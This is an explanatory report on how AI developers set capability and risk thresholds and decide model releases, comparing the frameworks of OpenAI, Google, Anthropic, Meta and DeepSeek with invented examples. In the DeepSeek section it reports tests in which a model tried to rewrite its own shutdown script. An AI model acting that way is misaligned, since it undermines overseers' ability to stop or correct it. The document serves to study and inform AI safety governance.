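# Public capability thresholds and case-by-case decisions in the release of AI models

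## Capability thresholds, release decisions and the two questions they raise

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. After training one, a company has to decide who may use it. Since 2023, several companies have published documents that state in advance what would make them hold a model back or add protections before release. In other release decisions, managers follow no published rule. They judge each model individually and may or may not explain their decision.

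The decision has more than two possible outcomes. Take an invented company that has just finished a model called Plover, which writes good software and is also rather good at breaking into other people's. The company could:

- Offer Plover to any customer who accepts the terms of use. This is general availability: a student with a bank card opens an account and is using Plover five minutes later.
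- Offer it only to users whom the company or a government has chosen, which is limited release. Forty banks and power companies get Plover to look for holes in their own systems.
- Publish the model's files for download. The files hold the weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, and anyone who has them can run Plover on their own machines. The company cannot take open weights back.
- Keep Plover for its own staff. Internal deployment means any use of a model by its own developer, whether or not outsiders have access. Here it is the only use: Plover helps to write the code for the next model.
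- Use it nowhere. The company locks the files away and nobody runs Plover, even inside the building.

Companies also combine these options or take them in sequence. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the British and American government institutes that tested it (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

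When customers use a model through a website or an API (the connection through which other programs send it requests), the company still runs the model and can watch, filter or cut off its use. With open weights, people download a copy of the model, and the company's filters do not necessarily come with it, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explained. A company can therefore have good reason to approve a model for its own servers but refuse to publish its weights.

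### How a threshold leads to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says it will require safeguards or hold a model back. A safeguard is a measure that lowers risk without removing the ability, such as a filter that blocks requests for attack code. METR (2025), a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities and developers' policies on them, included staged access, monitoring after release and encryption of the model's weights in an example framework. A developer publishes its thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision procedure in a safety framework, which Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework.

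In Plover's case, the company might publish a framework in January, while training is still under way, that includes a threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses the threshold if it finds and exploits an unknown flaw in widely used server software without human help. In June the company's testers let Plover attack ten test servers on its own, and it crosses the threshold by breaking into two of them through flaws that nobody had reported.

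The company may still release Plover under the framework, but only after adding a misuse filter and account monitoring, protecting the model's files against theft, and showing that these safeguards work. Hired attackers spend two weeks trying to get past the filter. The company puts Plover on general sale if they fail, but if they get through on the first afternoon, it offers the model only to the forty banks and power companies, or to no one outside the company. If the company releases Plover, it describes the tests and their results in a system card, the report a developer publishes about a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

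A risk threshold works differently. It is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever ability causes it. Suppose the company had promised to accept at most 0.1 extra break-ins a year that each do more than $100 million of damage. Now it has to do some arithmetic. Say that 200,000 people use Plover and that one in 10,000 of them would attempt such an attack once a year, which makes 20 attempts. Without Plover an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and with Plover 6%. The difference of five percentage points is Plover's uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when helped by a model. The expected harm is then

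20 attempts × 0.05 = 1 extra break-in a year,

ten times the limit. If the filter denies help to 19 attackers in 20, the figure drops to 0.05 and the company can put Plover on general sale. If the company publishes the weights, attackers can run Plover without the filter, and the figure climbs back to 1, or higher if more people download it. Plover's ability is the same throughout, and it is over the capability threshold throughout. The form of release and the safeguards make the whole difference to the risk.

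Developers have trouble using risk thresholds because the inputs are so uncertain. Nobody knows whether one user in 10,000 or one in ten million would attempt such an attack, and the risk estimate varies by the same factor of a thousand. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compared this with aviation in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such records. The Forum found that capability thresholds were the most common type, as a compromise, since they are an indirect proxy for risk but developers can test them more easily. It recommended compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training, at best as a first filter.

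The compromise still requires a risk estimate, though. Whoever wrote Plover's cyber threshold had to believe that a model with that ability would make serious harm too likely without safeguards. They made the estimate earlier and more roughly, and left the number out. People also disagree about what "too likely" means. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

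### Rule or single case, public or hidden

A release decision raises two questions that people often conflate. The first is whether the company applied a rule it had fixed beforehand or decided case by case, on the facts of one model. The second is whether the public can see how it decided. Either answer to the first question can go with either answer to the second, so there are four combinations. In all four invented examples below, Plover ends up in limited release.

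| | Public | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The company's framework, online since January, reserves for vetted users any model that breaks into a test server. Plover broke into two. | The company has the same rule in an internal manual. It applies the rule to every model and never mentions it. |
| Single case | The company has no rule. Its directors discuss Plover for a week, conclude that power companies need until autumn to repair their systems, and publish their reasons. | The directors hold the same discussion, reach the same conclusion, and tell the public that the company is short of computing capacity. |

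Both examples in the "hidden" column are covert decisions. A decision is covert when the company hides its existence, criteria or reasons from the public, whether or not the decision follows a rule. Some decisions are more covert than others. The public may know that Plover is in limited release but not why, or may never learn that Plover exists.

The debate usually compares published rules with secret case-by-case decisions, leaving out unpublished rules and publicly explained case-by-case decisions. The Frontier Model Forum's brief comes close to this. It warns that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become more "ad hoc", and it says thresholds make decisions inside the company more efficient and support accountability and outside oversight. But the efficiency comes from having a rule, so the company with the internal manual benefits too. Much of the accountability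 comes from publication, and the directors who explained their worry about power companies provided a good deal of it without any rule.

A rule published in advance, unlike reasons published afterwards, lets outsiders work out before a launch what the company ought to do and object if it does something else. Comparing the rule with a secret meeting doesn't show whether this advantage is worth a rule's rigidity, because almost any process would look better than a secret meeting.

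Hidden decisions are also hard to sort from outside. The research firm SemiAnalysis went through 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of them, as reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have tested those models privately. Some may have followed strict internal rules and others nothing at all, and the public record would look the same. (SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.)

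Critics of case-by-case decisions often call them arbitrary. A decision-maker acts arbitrarily by treating like cases differently without a reason that can be stated. Suppose the company finishes a second model, Dunlin, with the same test results, safeguards and intended customers as Plover. If it puts Dunlin on general sale and holds Plover back, and nobody in the company can say what distinguishes them, the decision is arbitrary. It isn't arbitrary if the directors can say that a flaw Plover exploits is still open and the one Dunlin exploits is now closed. A rival's launch of a similar model that week may well be a bad reason to release Dunlin, but acting on it isn't arbitrary by this definition, provided the company would have done the same for Plover.

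Secrecy is a separate fault from arbitrariness. The company with the internal manual is secretive but not arbitrary, because it treats every model alike. A company that announced both the Plover and the Dunlin decisions on its website, with no reason for deciding them differently, would still be arbitrary. People confuse the two faults because secrecy makes arbitrariness hard to detect. To catch a company treating like cases differently, an outsider needs at least two cases and enough detail about each to see that they are alike.

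### Safety frameworks since 2023

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks. Four more joined later. When METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in August 2024, it had only three detailed policies to compare, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

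By March 2025 METR counted twelve companies with frontier AI safety policies, having added Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the same twelve, though some of the policies had become a little firmer. Between the two editions, the number of policies with conditions for halting deployment rose from eight to nine, and the number with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight.

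The figure of twelve counts published policies, and METR found capability thresholds in only nine of them, all except those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. METR has said that listing a document does not mean endorsing it. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also covered the other eight of the twenty Seoul signatories. It recorded that IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. The other six, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, had published nothing similar.

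Meanwhile, publication was becoming a legal matter. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to define measurable risk tiers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and a panel of experts graded nine developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that all five except xAI had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

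Chinese companies came to this later. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged strongly similar to the international efforts. Frameworks were slow to follow. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published one with the consultancy Concordia AI, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese companies that signed at Seoul had met their commitments at the time. Using evidence up to 3 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), official guidance from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has an appendix on grading risks, but SemiAnalysis reads the document as imposing no mandatory duties tied to a model's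 capabilities.

In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks. The model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted to test and strengthen its controls before releasing them (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai had no framework on record two months earlier, so this looks like a one-off decision with published reasons.

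On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy with three tiers. It assigns them by comparing a model's abilities in each risk area with those of the strongest open-weight and frontier models, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). It assesses open weights and its hosted service separately, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). One framework and one explained delay are weak evidence of a general spread, but DeepSeek's policy is notable because the company had built its reputation on releasing its weights freely.

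DeepSeek's policy is also hard to place in a single box of the table. The rule is public, at least in outline. The document DeepSeek put online is a summary, according to its title as given in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek may publish a top-tier model's weights only if its analysis finds a sufficient margin of safety below its red lines, and it must record that margin internally. Outsiders can therefore read the test, but the policy as reported does not promise them the evidence that a model passed it.

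## How published thresholds are written and applied

The company in the Plover example drew its cyber threshold at an unknown flaw in widely used server software. It could have drawn the line lower, at flaws already reported, or higher, at the software that runs power stations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes setting the line by starting from the amount of risk that people are willing to tolerate and working back to the ability that would exceed it.

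### From a tolerated risk to a capability threshold

The derivation has four steps:

1. Choose a harm and the highest chance of it that is acceptable. This is the risk threshold.
2. Map the paths that lead from an AI model's abilities to that harm.
3. Find the ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. This becomes the capability threshold.
4. Find the safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit. A model that crosses the capability threshold must have them.

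Once a risk threshold has been used to set a capability threshold, testers only have to measure the capability, without making a new risk estimate for every release. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk thresholds to decide which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues found this indirect use of risk thresholds less common than direct use, in which a company estimates a project's risk and compares it with the threshold.

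An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a government tolerates a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that somebody carries out a mass-casualty attack. Each year 50 groups try, and each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success without AI. The baseline is then

50 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/20,000 a year,

which is half the limit. (Adding up the chances like this ignores the possibility that two groups succeed in the same year, which is far too small to matter here.) A new AI model may use up the other half. If every group gets hold of the model, it may at most double each group's chance, to 2 in 1,000,000.

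Testers can't measure such a doubling directly, so they need the map from step 2. Suppose an attack has three stages and a group gets through each one 1% of the time. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000,000. A model that raises the success rate at one stage from 1% to 2% doubles that chance. The company could set its capability threshold at lifting novices above 2% at any one stage, and could at least try to test for this with volunteers on a harmless stand-in task.

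The same figures determine the required safeguards. A model that raises one stage to 5% increases each group's chance to 5 in 1,000,000 and the total to 250 in 1,000,000. That adds 200 in 1,000,000, but the limit allows an increase of only 50, so the safeguards must deny the model's help to at least three in four groups. A model that raises all three stages to exactly 2% passes the test for each stage, but it multiplies each group's chance by eight and raises the total to four times the limit.

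The result also depends heavily on the number of groups:

| Groups trying each year | Risk before any model exists | What the model may do to each group's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 50,000 | multiply it by 5 |
| 50 | 1 in 20,000 | double it |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | nothing |
| 200 | 1 in 5,000 | the risk is already twice the limit |

With 200 groups, the risk exceeds the limit before anyone has trained a model. The government could then forbid every model that provides any uplift, but the existing risk of 1 in 5,000 would remain. It could also raise the limit, or limit the increase in risk instead of the total. Koessler and colleagues take this last approach in their own illustration, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. If a model may add 1 in 20,000 whatever the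 baseline, then with 200 groups it may raise each group's chance by a quarter.

No AI company knows how many groups there are, so one that was keen to release its model could assume 20 and allow itself a fivefold increase. Koessler and colleagues list this incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the arguments against risk thresholds. For now, they want companies to define risk thresholds, use them to inform but not mechanically determine capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

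Someone also has to choose the 1 in 10,000 figure, which means weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to do it. Other industries sometimes use two thresholds where a single one would be too rigid. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in 1,000,000 is broadly acceptable.

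In 2024, Koessler and colleagues saw no sign that AI companies had clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. The frameworks that developers have published or revised since then often describe the severity fairly concretely, but they express the probability in vague words such as "acceptable", "sufficiently" and "substantially".

### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework begins with a test of which risks deserve a threshold at all. In the version of April 2025, a category of risk has to meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it. The harm must be:

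- plausible, with a credible path from the model to the damage
- measurable, so that OpenAI can test for the relevant ability
- severe, which OpenAI puts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage
- net new, in that people could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that nobody could step in and repair the damage as it unfolded

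Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet the criteria. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open up new ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* puts a model at Critical if, with suitable tools and access, it can attack a wide range of well-defended systems through flaws that nobody knew about, doing both the searching and the exploiting with no human directing it along the way.

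OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model that reaches its High threshold, and during development as well if the model reaches its Critical threshold. OpenAI could finish training a High model with few protections and keep it from customers until a misuse filter works. Adding safeguards after training would be too late for a Critical model, because thieves could already have copied the weights from the training servers, or the model itself could have done damage during a test.

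OpenAI's own staff run most of the tests. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees, reviews the results and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, softened the wording on review. It says determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which allows some to be made without the group seeing them. OpenAI publishes a system card for the public.

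Outsiders have recently gained more access to the evidence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that can give the firms' researchers unfinished models, source code, training data and conversations with OpenAI's engineers. METR will examine alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. As reported, the agreements let the firms investigate and publish, but not approve or veto a release.

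OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, after its model Astra had come close to the Critical cyber threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing thresholds, and it seems not to have published a new version by early December.

OpenAI's posts, however, describe parts of a successor to the 2025 text. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of structured, evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear engineers write to show that a risk is under control. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify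 the practice. By November it was requiring a safety review each time a model moved from research to employee use, and again from employee use to outside customers. Under the 2025 text, the main gate for a High model comes before release to customers, and the newer procedure adds one before use by employees.

### Google and Anthropic: room for judgement

Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April. Its main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, and then the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so. This resembles steps 2 and 3 of the derivation, but Google doesn't publish a number from step 1. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine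 learning research, where the worry is that a model could speed up AI development beyond society's ability to manage it.

Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant rather than severe risks. Google has so far set them for weapons and for machine learning research and misalignment, but not for cyberattacks.

Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google runs "early warning evaluations." Testers give the model extra tools and computing power, since customers and attackers will do the same. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which Google sets below the critical level so that a model reaches it first. As a hypothetical example, if the critical level were breaking into five of ten test servers and Google expected models to break into two more with each round of testing, it would set the alert at three.

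When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means safeguards. If Google concludes that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, it may move the alert threshold instead. Google repeats the full assessment for a later version of the same model only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

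A model that has reached a critical level for misuse can go to customers once Google, informed by a safety case, judges the remaining risk acceptable. Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely the model will be available, how often related harms have happened, and what other public models can already do. If other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google says, releasing one more probably adds little risk. It also acknowledges that its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis".

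For misuse, Google requires these deployment safeguards only when a model is deployed outside the company. For machine learning research, it also requires them for high-risk internal deployment, but not for further development. OpenAI's written policy goes further at the Critical level, requiring safeguards while a model is still in training.

Google is less specific about who signs off. It refers to "the appropriate governance function", for example when it allows a release to a few trusted testers without the full assessment. It has published reports on its framework tests alongside some major models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

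The rule on protecting weights is looser still. Google can meet it by reaching a recommended level of security, by matching the security of comparable models, or by judging that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The last option makes sense for an open model, because guarding files against theft is pointless if anyone can download them. It also means Google can openly release a model above a critical level based on that judgment, with no fixed limit on the benefits or risks.

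The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, keeps capability thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help people create novel chemical or biological weapons. It also adds regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must describe the overall danger from its models with their current safeguards. A threshold test is narrower, since it determines only whether one model has one ability.

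The addition addresses the problem in the invented example, where a model stays below three separate thresholds but is dangerous because its capabilities combine. An overall assessment could identify such a model, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a test score because a conclusion about total risk depends more on judgement.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that the policy created, make the final decisions. The new policy separates what Anthropic commits to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some of the stronger safeguards are recommendations, so a reader has to check which list a measure is on before treating it as a commitment.

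### Meta: contribution to a catastrophe

Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with a list of catastrophic outcomes in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. For each outcome, Meta writes threat scenarios that distinguish between state and non-state attackers and between skilled and unskilled ones, then identifies the abilities that would make each scenario possible. A model reaches a threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to one of the scenarios.

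Meta has no fixed set of tests for this. Its staff compare each model with a reference class of similar ones and use early results to decide what to test next. For instance, once a model can write code to a certain standard, they would typically test whether it can attack computer systems. They usually test a version without safeguards to find the worst case before looking at what the safeguards achieve. A flexible programme can keep up with new abilities, but outsiders can't predict before a launch which tests Meta will run, so a missing test is harder to notice.

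At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk hold most of the authority. They use the test results to rate the model as critical, high, or moderate-or-lower. The rating determines the measures Meta must take before it can consider deployment. If the model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario, Meta proceeds only when safeguards are in place and validated. The text isn't quite consistent about who gives final approval. In one passage either of the two can approve deployment, and in another the Chief AI Officer must approve it.

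The Director, who measures the risk, works under the Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for the company's AI. Employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, but the reports go to the same two people and to Meta's internal governance staff. The board has general oversight.

Meta promises a good deal of disclosure. It will publish a preparedness report with each frontier release, open or closed, covering:

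- the risk rating in each area and the evidence for it
- results for comparable models and, where relevant, for human experts
- the safeguards and the reasons for thinking them adequate
- known problems that might make the safety tests a poor guide to the real world
- the reasons for the decision to deploy

Meta may redact trade secrets, but says it will explain redactions where it safely can. It will also update a report after a major incident or when a closed model becomes open. However, Meta can try a model on a limited percentage of users before general release, after only a preliminary assessment. Findings from those trials appear in the later report, so some members of the public may use a model before anyone outside Meta can read about its risks.

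### DeepSeek: a comparison with everyone else

DeepSeek published its December policy as a 12-page document, the *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, in the Transparency Center on its website. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) and the Chinese technology journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describe it in detail.

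In each area, DeepSeek's testers assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given channel reduce the risk enough. A comparison with existing models places the model in one of three levels, which determines the conditions for publishing its weights. According to ChinaTechNews, the frontier models in the comparison are closed and available through an API.

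| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No publication unless the red-line analysis finds a recorded margin of safety |

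A red line marks a danger that DeepSeek considers unacceptable regardless of what other models can do. Unlike the levels, which are based on comparison with other models, the red lines are a matter of judgement. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* quotes DeepSeek as basing the lines mainly on expert opinion and the emerging international discussion. Some of the categories come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Lab. There are no numerical limits, so careful experts could disagree about whether a given margin is sufficient.

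DeepSeek compares models area by area because an average can mislead. As Exame pointed out, a model may trail the leaders in general rankings and still have a worrying ability at one task. If Plover were a DeepSeek model, it could be rated L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks, and the L3 rating alone would block the release of its weights.

Approval for the website and API doesn't cover releasing the weights for download. Before an open-weight release, DeepSeek's testers switch off the model's filters and test it again in all four areas.

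Recent tests suggest that it matters whether a model is evaluated with or without its provider's filters. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its model DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and the results appeared on 25 November. According to ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the filters and in 12% with them. Testing only the online service, which includes the filters, would have missed most of this behaviour.

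The two accounts differ on what an L2 model needs before it goes online. In 程's list, only the test without filters and the staged release are specific to open weights, so the online service would also need the committee's approval. ChinaTechNews presents all the conditions as requirements for publishing weights. According to 凤凰网, if DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can suspend the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

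DeepSeek's AI science and technology ethics committee supervises this process. It has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* adds that the committee may include outside experts and that DeepSeek will review the policy at least once a year. DeepSeek separates the teams that evaluate safety from those that manage releases, but the committee that approves the result includes people from the safety, model and product teams.

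DeepSeek will publish a model card, its equivalent of a system card, with each release. The card must confirm that the company assessed the model under the policy and summarise both the results, including any from outside evaluators, and the reasons for release. For an L3 model, outsiders would learn roughly why DeepSeek believes there is a margin of safety but would not be able to check its size.

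### What happens when competitors advance

Because DeepSeek's levels depend on other companies' models, a model can change level while its own abilities stay the same. Take Plover again, with invented scores out of 100 for cyber ability:

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest open-weight model | 50 | 65 |
| Leading closed model | 70 | 85 |
| Plover | 60 | 60 |
| Plover's level under a relative rule like DeepSeek's | L2 | L1 |
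| Absolute threshold at 55 | crossed | crossed |

The company needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval to publish Plover's weights in January, but it can follow the standard procedure in July. An absolute threshold would require the same safeguards in both months.

A sensible argument for the relative rule is that by July an attacker can download a stronger model elsewhere, so Plover gives him very little he doesn't already have. Holding it back would deprive researchers and defenders of some benefit and protect hardly anyone. Google allows for what rival models can do on the same reasoning, but at a later stage. Its thresholds are absolute, and Google makes the comparison when it decides how much risk remains acceptable. Under a related clause added in 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

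If every developer reasons this way, the total risk can stay above the limit. In the invented example with 50 groups, suppose two companies each have a model that multiplies every group's chance by five. The first to release its model without safeguards raises the total risk to two and a half times the limit. The second can then say, correctly, that its own release adds almost nothing. If the first company later installs a filter, the second model keeps the risk where it was, so the first company can say that its filter is pointless. Neither has an incentive to add safeguards alone, and the risk stays at two and a half times the limit. Google makes a similar point when it warns that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless developers apply them broadly.

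DeepSeek's own releases may also raise its threshold. If the committee approves an L2 model and DeepSeek publishes the weights, that model becomes the strongest downloadable model and therefore the new point of comparison, unless DeepSeek excludes its own models. The next model would then count as L1 if it were slightly weaker at cyberattacks, even if it were better at everything else.

The red lines are supposed to stop such a drift, since they don't depend on competitors. But DeepSeek requires the red-line analysis only for L2 and L3. If a careless competitor published a model well past a red line, a DeepSeek model just behind it would be L1 and wouldn't need the analysis. Only DeepSeek's general promise not to release a model with unacceptable remaining risk could then prevent its release, and the company would be applying that promise without the analysis designed to identify the danger.

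The same mechanism can make the rule stricter. If American companies offer their strongest cyber models only to vetted customers, and DeepSeek counts only models that it can reach through an API, then the frontier it uses for comparison will stay the same even as the actual frontier advances. A DeepSeek model could then be rated L3 even though better models exist in limited release.

Absolute thresholds become outdated in a different way. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's careless release can't make OpenAI's next model look harmless. But as ordinary search tools and older models improve, more of the measured uplift is help that anyone can already get elsewhere, and OpenAI may require strong safeguards for a model that adds little to current risk. The risk at a fixed level of capability also changes with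 the number of attackers. If the number of groups planning attacks rises from 50 to 100, the acceptable uplift in the earlier example falls from a doubling to nothing, so a threshold set for 50 groups is too high.

OpenAI has since proposed capability thresholds for all developers to share. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a post in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggest that developers prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If its rivals also adopted the thresholds, a developer could no longer use a less careful rival as an excuse.

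Perplexity measures general ability, though, and DeepSeek rates each risk area separately because a general measure can miss a dangerous ability in one area. OpenAI also proposes other evaluations, which would have to catch most of the risks in cybersecurity and biology. Altman and Brockman would let the limits rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, so these limits would change too, but for reasons other than a competitor's latest release.

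The table below compares the five frameworks. A consequence counts as binding if the company has made it a condition for going ahead, and as advisory if it is only a recommendation or one factor among several. These labels do not indicate whether anyone outside the company can legally enforce the consequence.

| Framework | Trigger | Consequence | Who decides | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
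| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025 version, rewrite announced) | Absolute: High or Critical ability, partly against a 2021 baseline | Binding: safeguards before deployment at High, also during development at Critical; OpenAI may relax them if a rival has released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | System cards; findings from some outside assessors |
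| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | Absolute: Tracked and Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alerts | Binding requirement to reach "acceptable" risk; rivals' abilities and safeguards are advisory factors in that judgement | "The appropriate governance function" | The framework; test reports for some major models |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.x | Absolute capability thresholds, plus an assessment of overall risk | Mixed: binding for Anthropic's own commitments, advisory for its industry-wide recommendations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | System cards and regular Risk Reports |
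| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Absolute: substantial contribution to a catastrophic threat scenario | Binding: validated safeguards before the model goes ahead | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | A preparedness report for each frontier release, with redactions |
| DeepSeek, policy of 3 December 2026 | Relative: comparison with the best open and frontier models in each risk area, plus absolute red lines set by expert judgement | Binding: conditions at L2; at L3 no open weights without a margin of safety | Ethics committee of at least seven, mostly or wholly DeepSeek staff | A model card with summarised results and reasons, but not the full safety-margin analysis |

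## The case for declaring thresholds in advance

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek set different thresholds, but each sets at least some of them before it has a model to apply them to. A company could instead assess each model closely once it is finished. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of a safety framework in 2023, argued against waiting until then in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

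### If-then commitments

Karnofsky proposes if-then commitments of this form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations, or safeguards, aren't ready, the developer delays release, or development itself, until they are.

His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make one, and very few of those want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give the knowledge to anyone who did want to. The commitment goes like this:

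1. Name the tripwire. The model can coach a malicious person until he has a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon that does catastrophic damage. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%. He pictures someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.
2. Attach the conditions. The developer may offer such a model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.
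3. Settle what happens if the developer can't meet them. It doesn't deploy the model or even keep it. In practice it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.
4. Find tests that show how near the tripwire is. The ideal experiment would put novices in a laboratory with the model and tell them to make the weapon, which nobody is going to run. Testers can substitute a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model in a chat, to learn where advice helps most, and later put the same questions to a real model.
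5. Leave a buffer, as Google does with its alert threshold, by acting when the tests suggest that the ability is near.

The simplest tests to run consist of questions about biology or chemistry. They are designed to be easier than guiding a novice through making a biological or chemical weapon, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold. A good score is mainly a reason to run a harder test.

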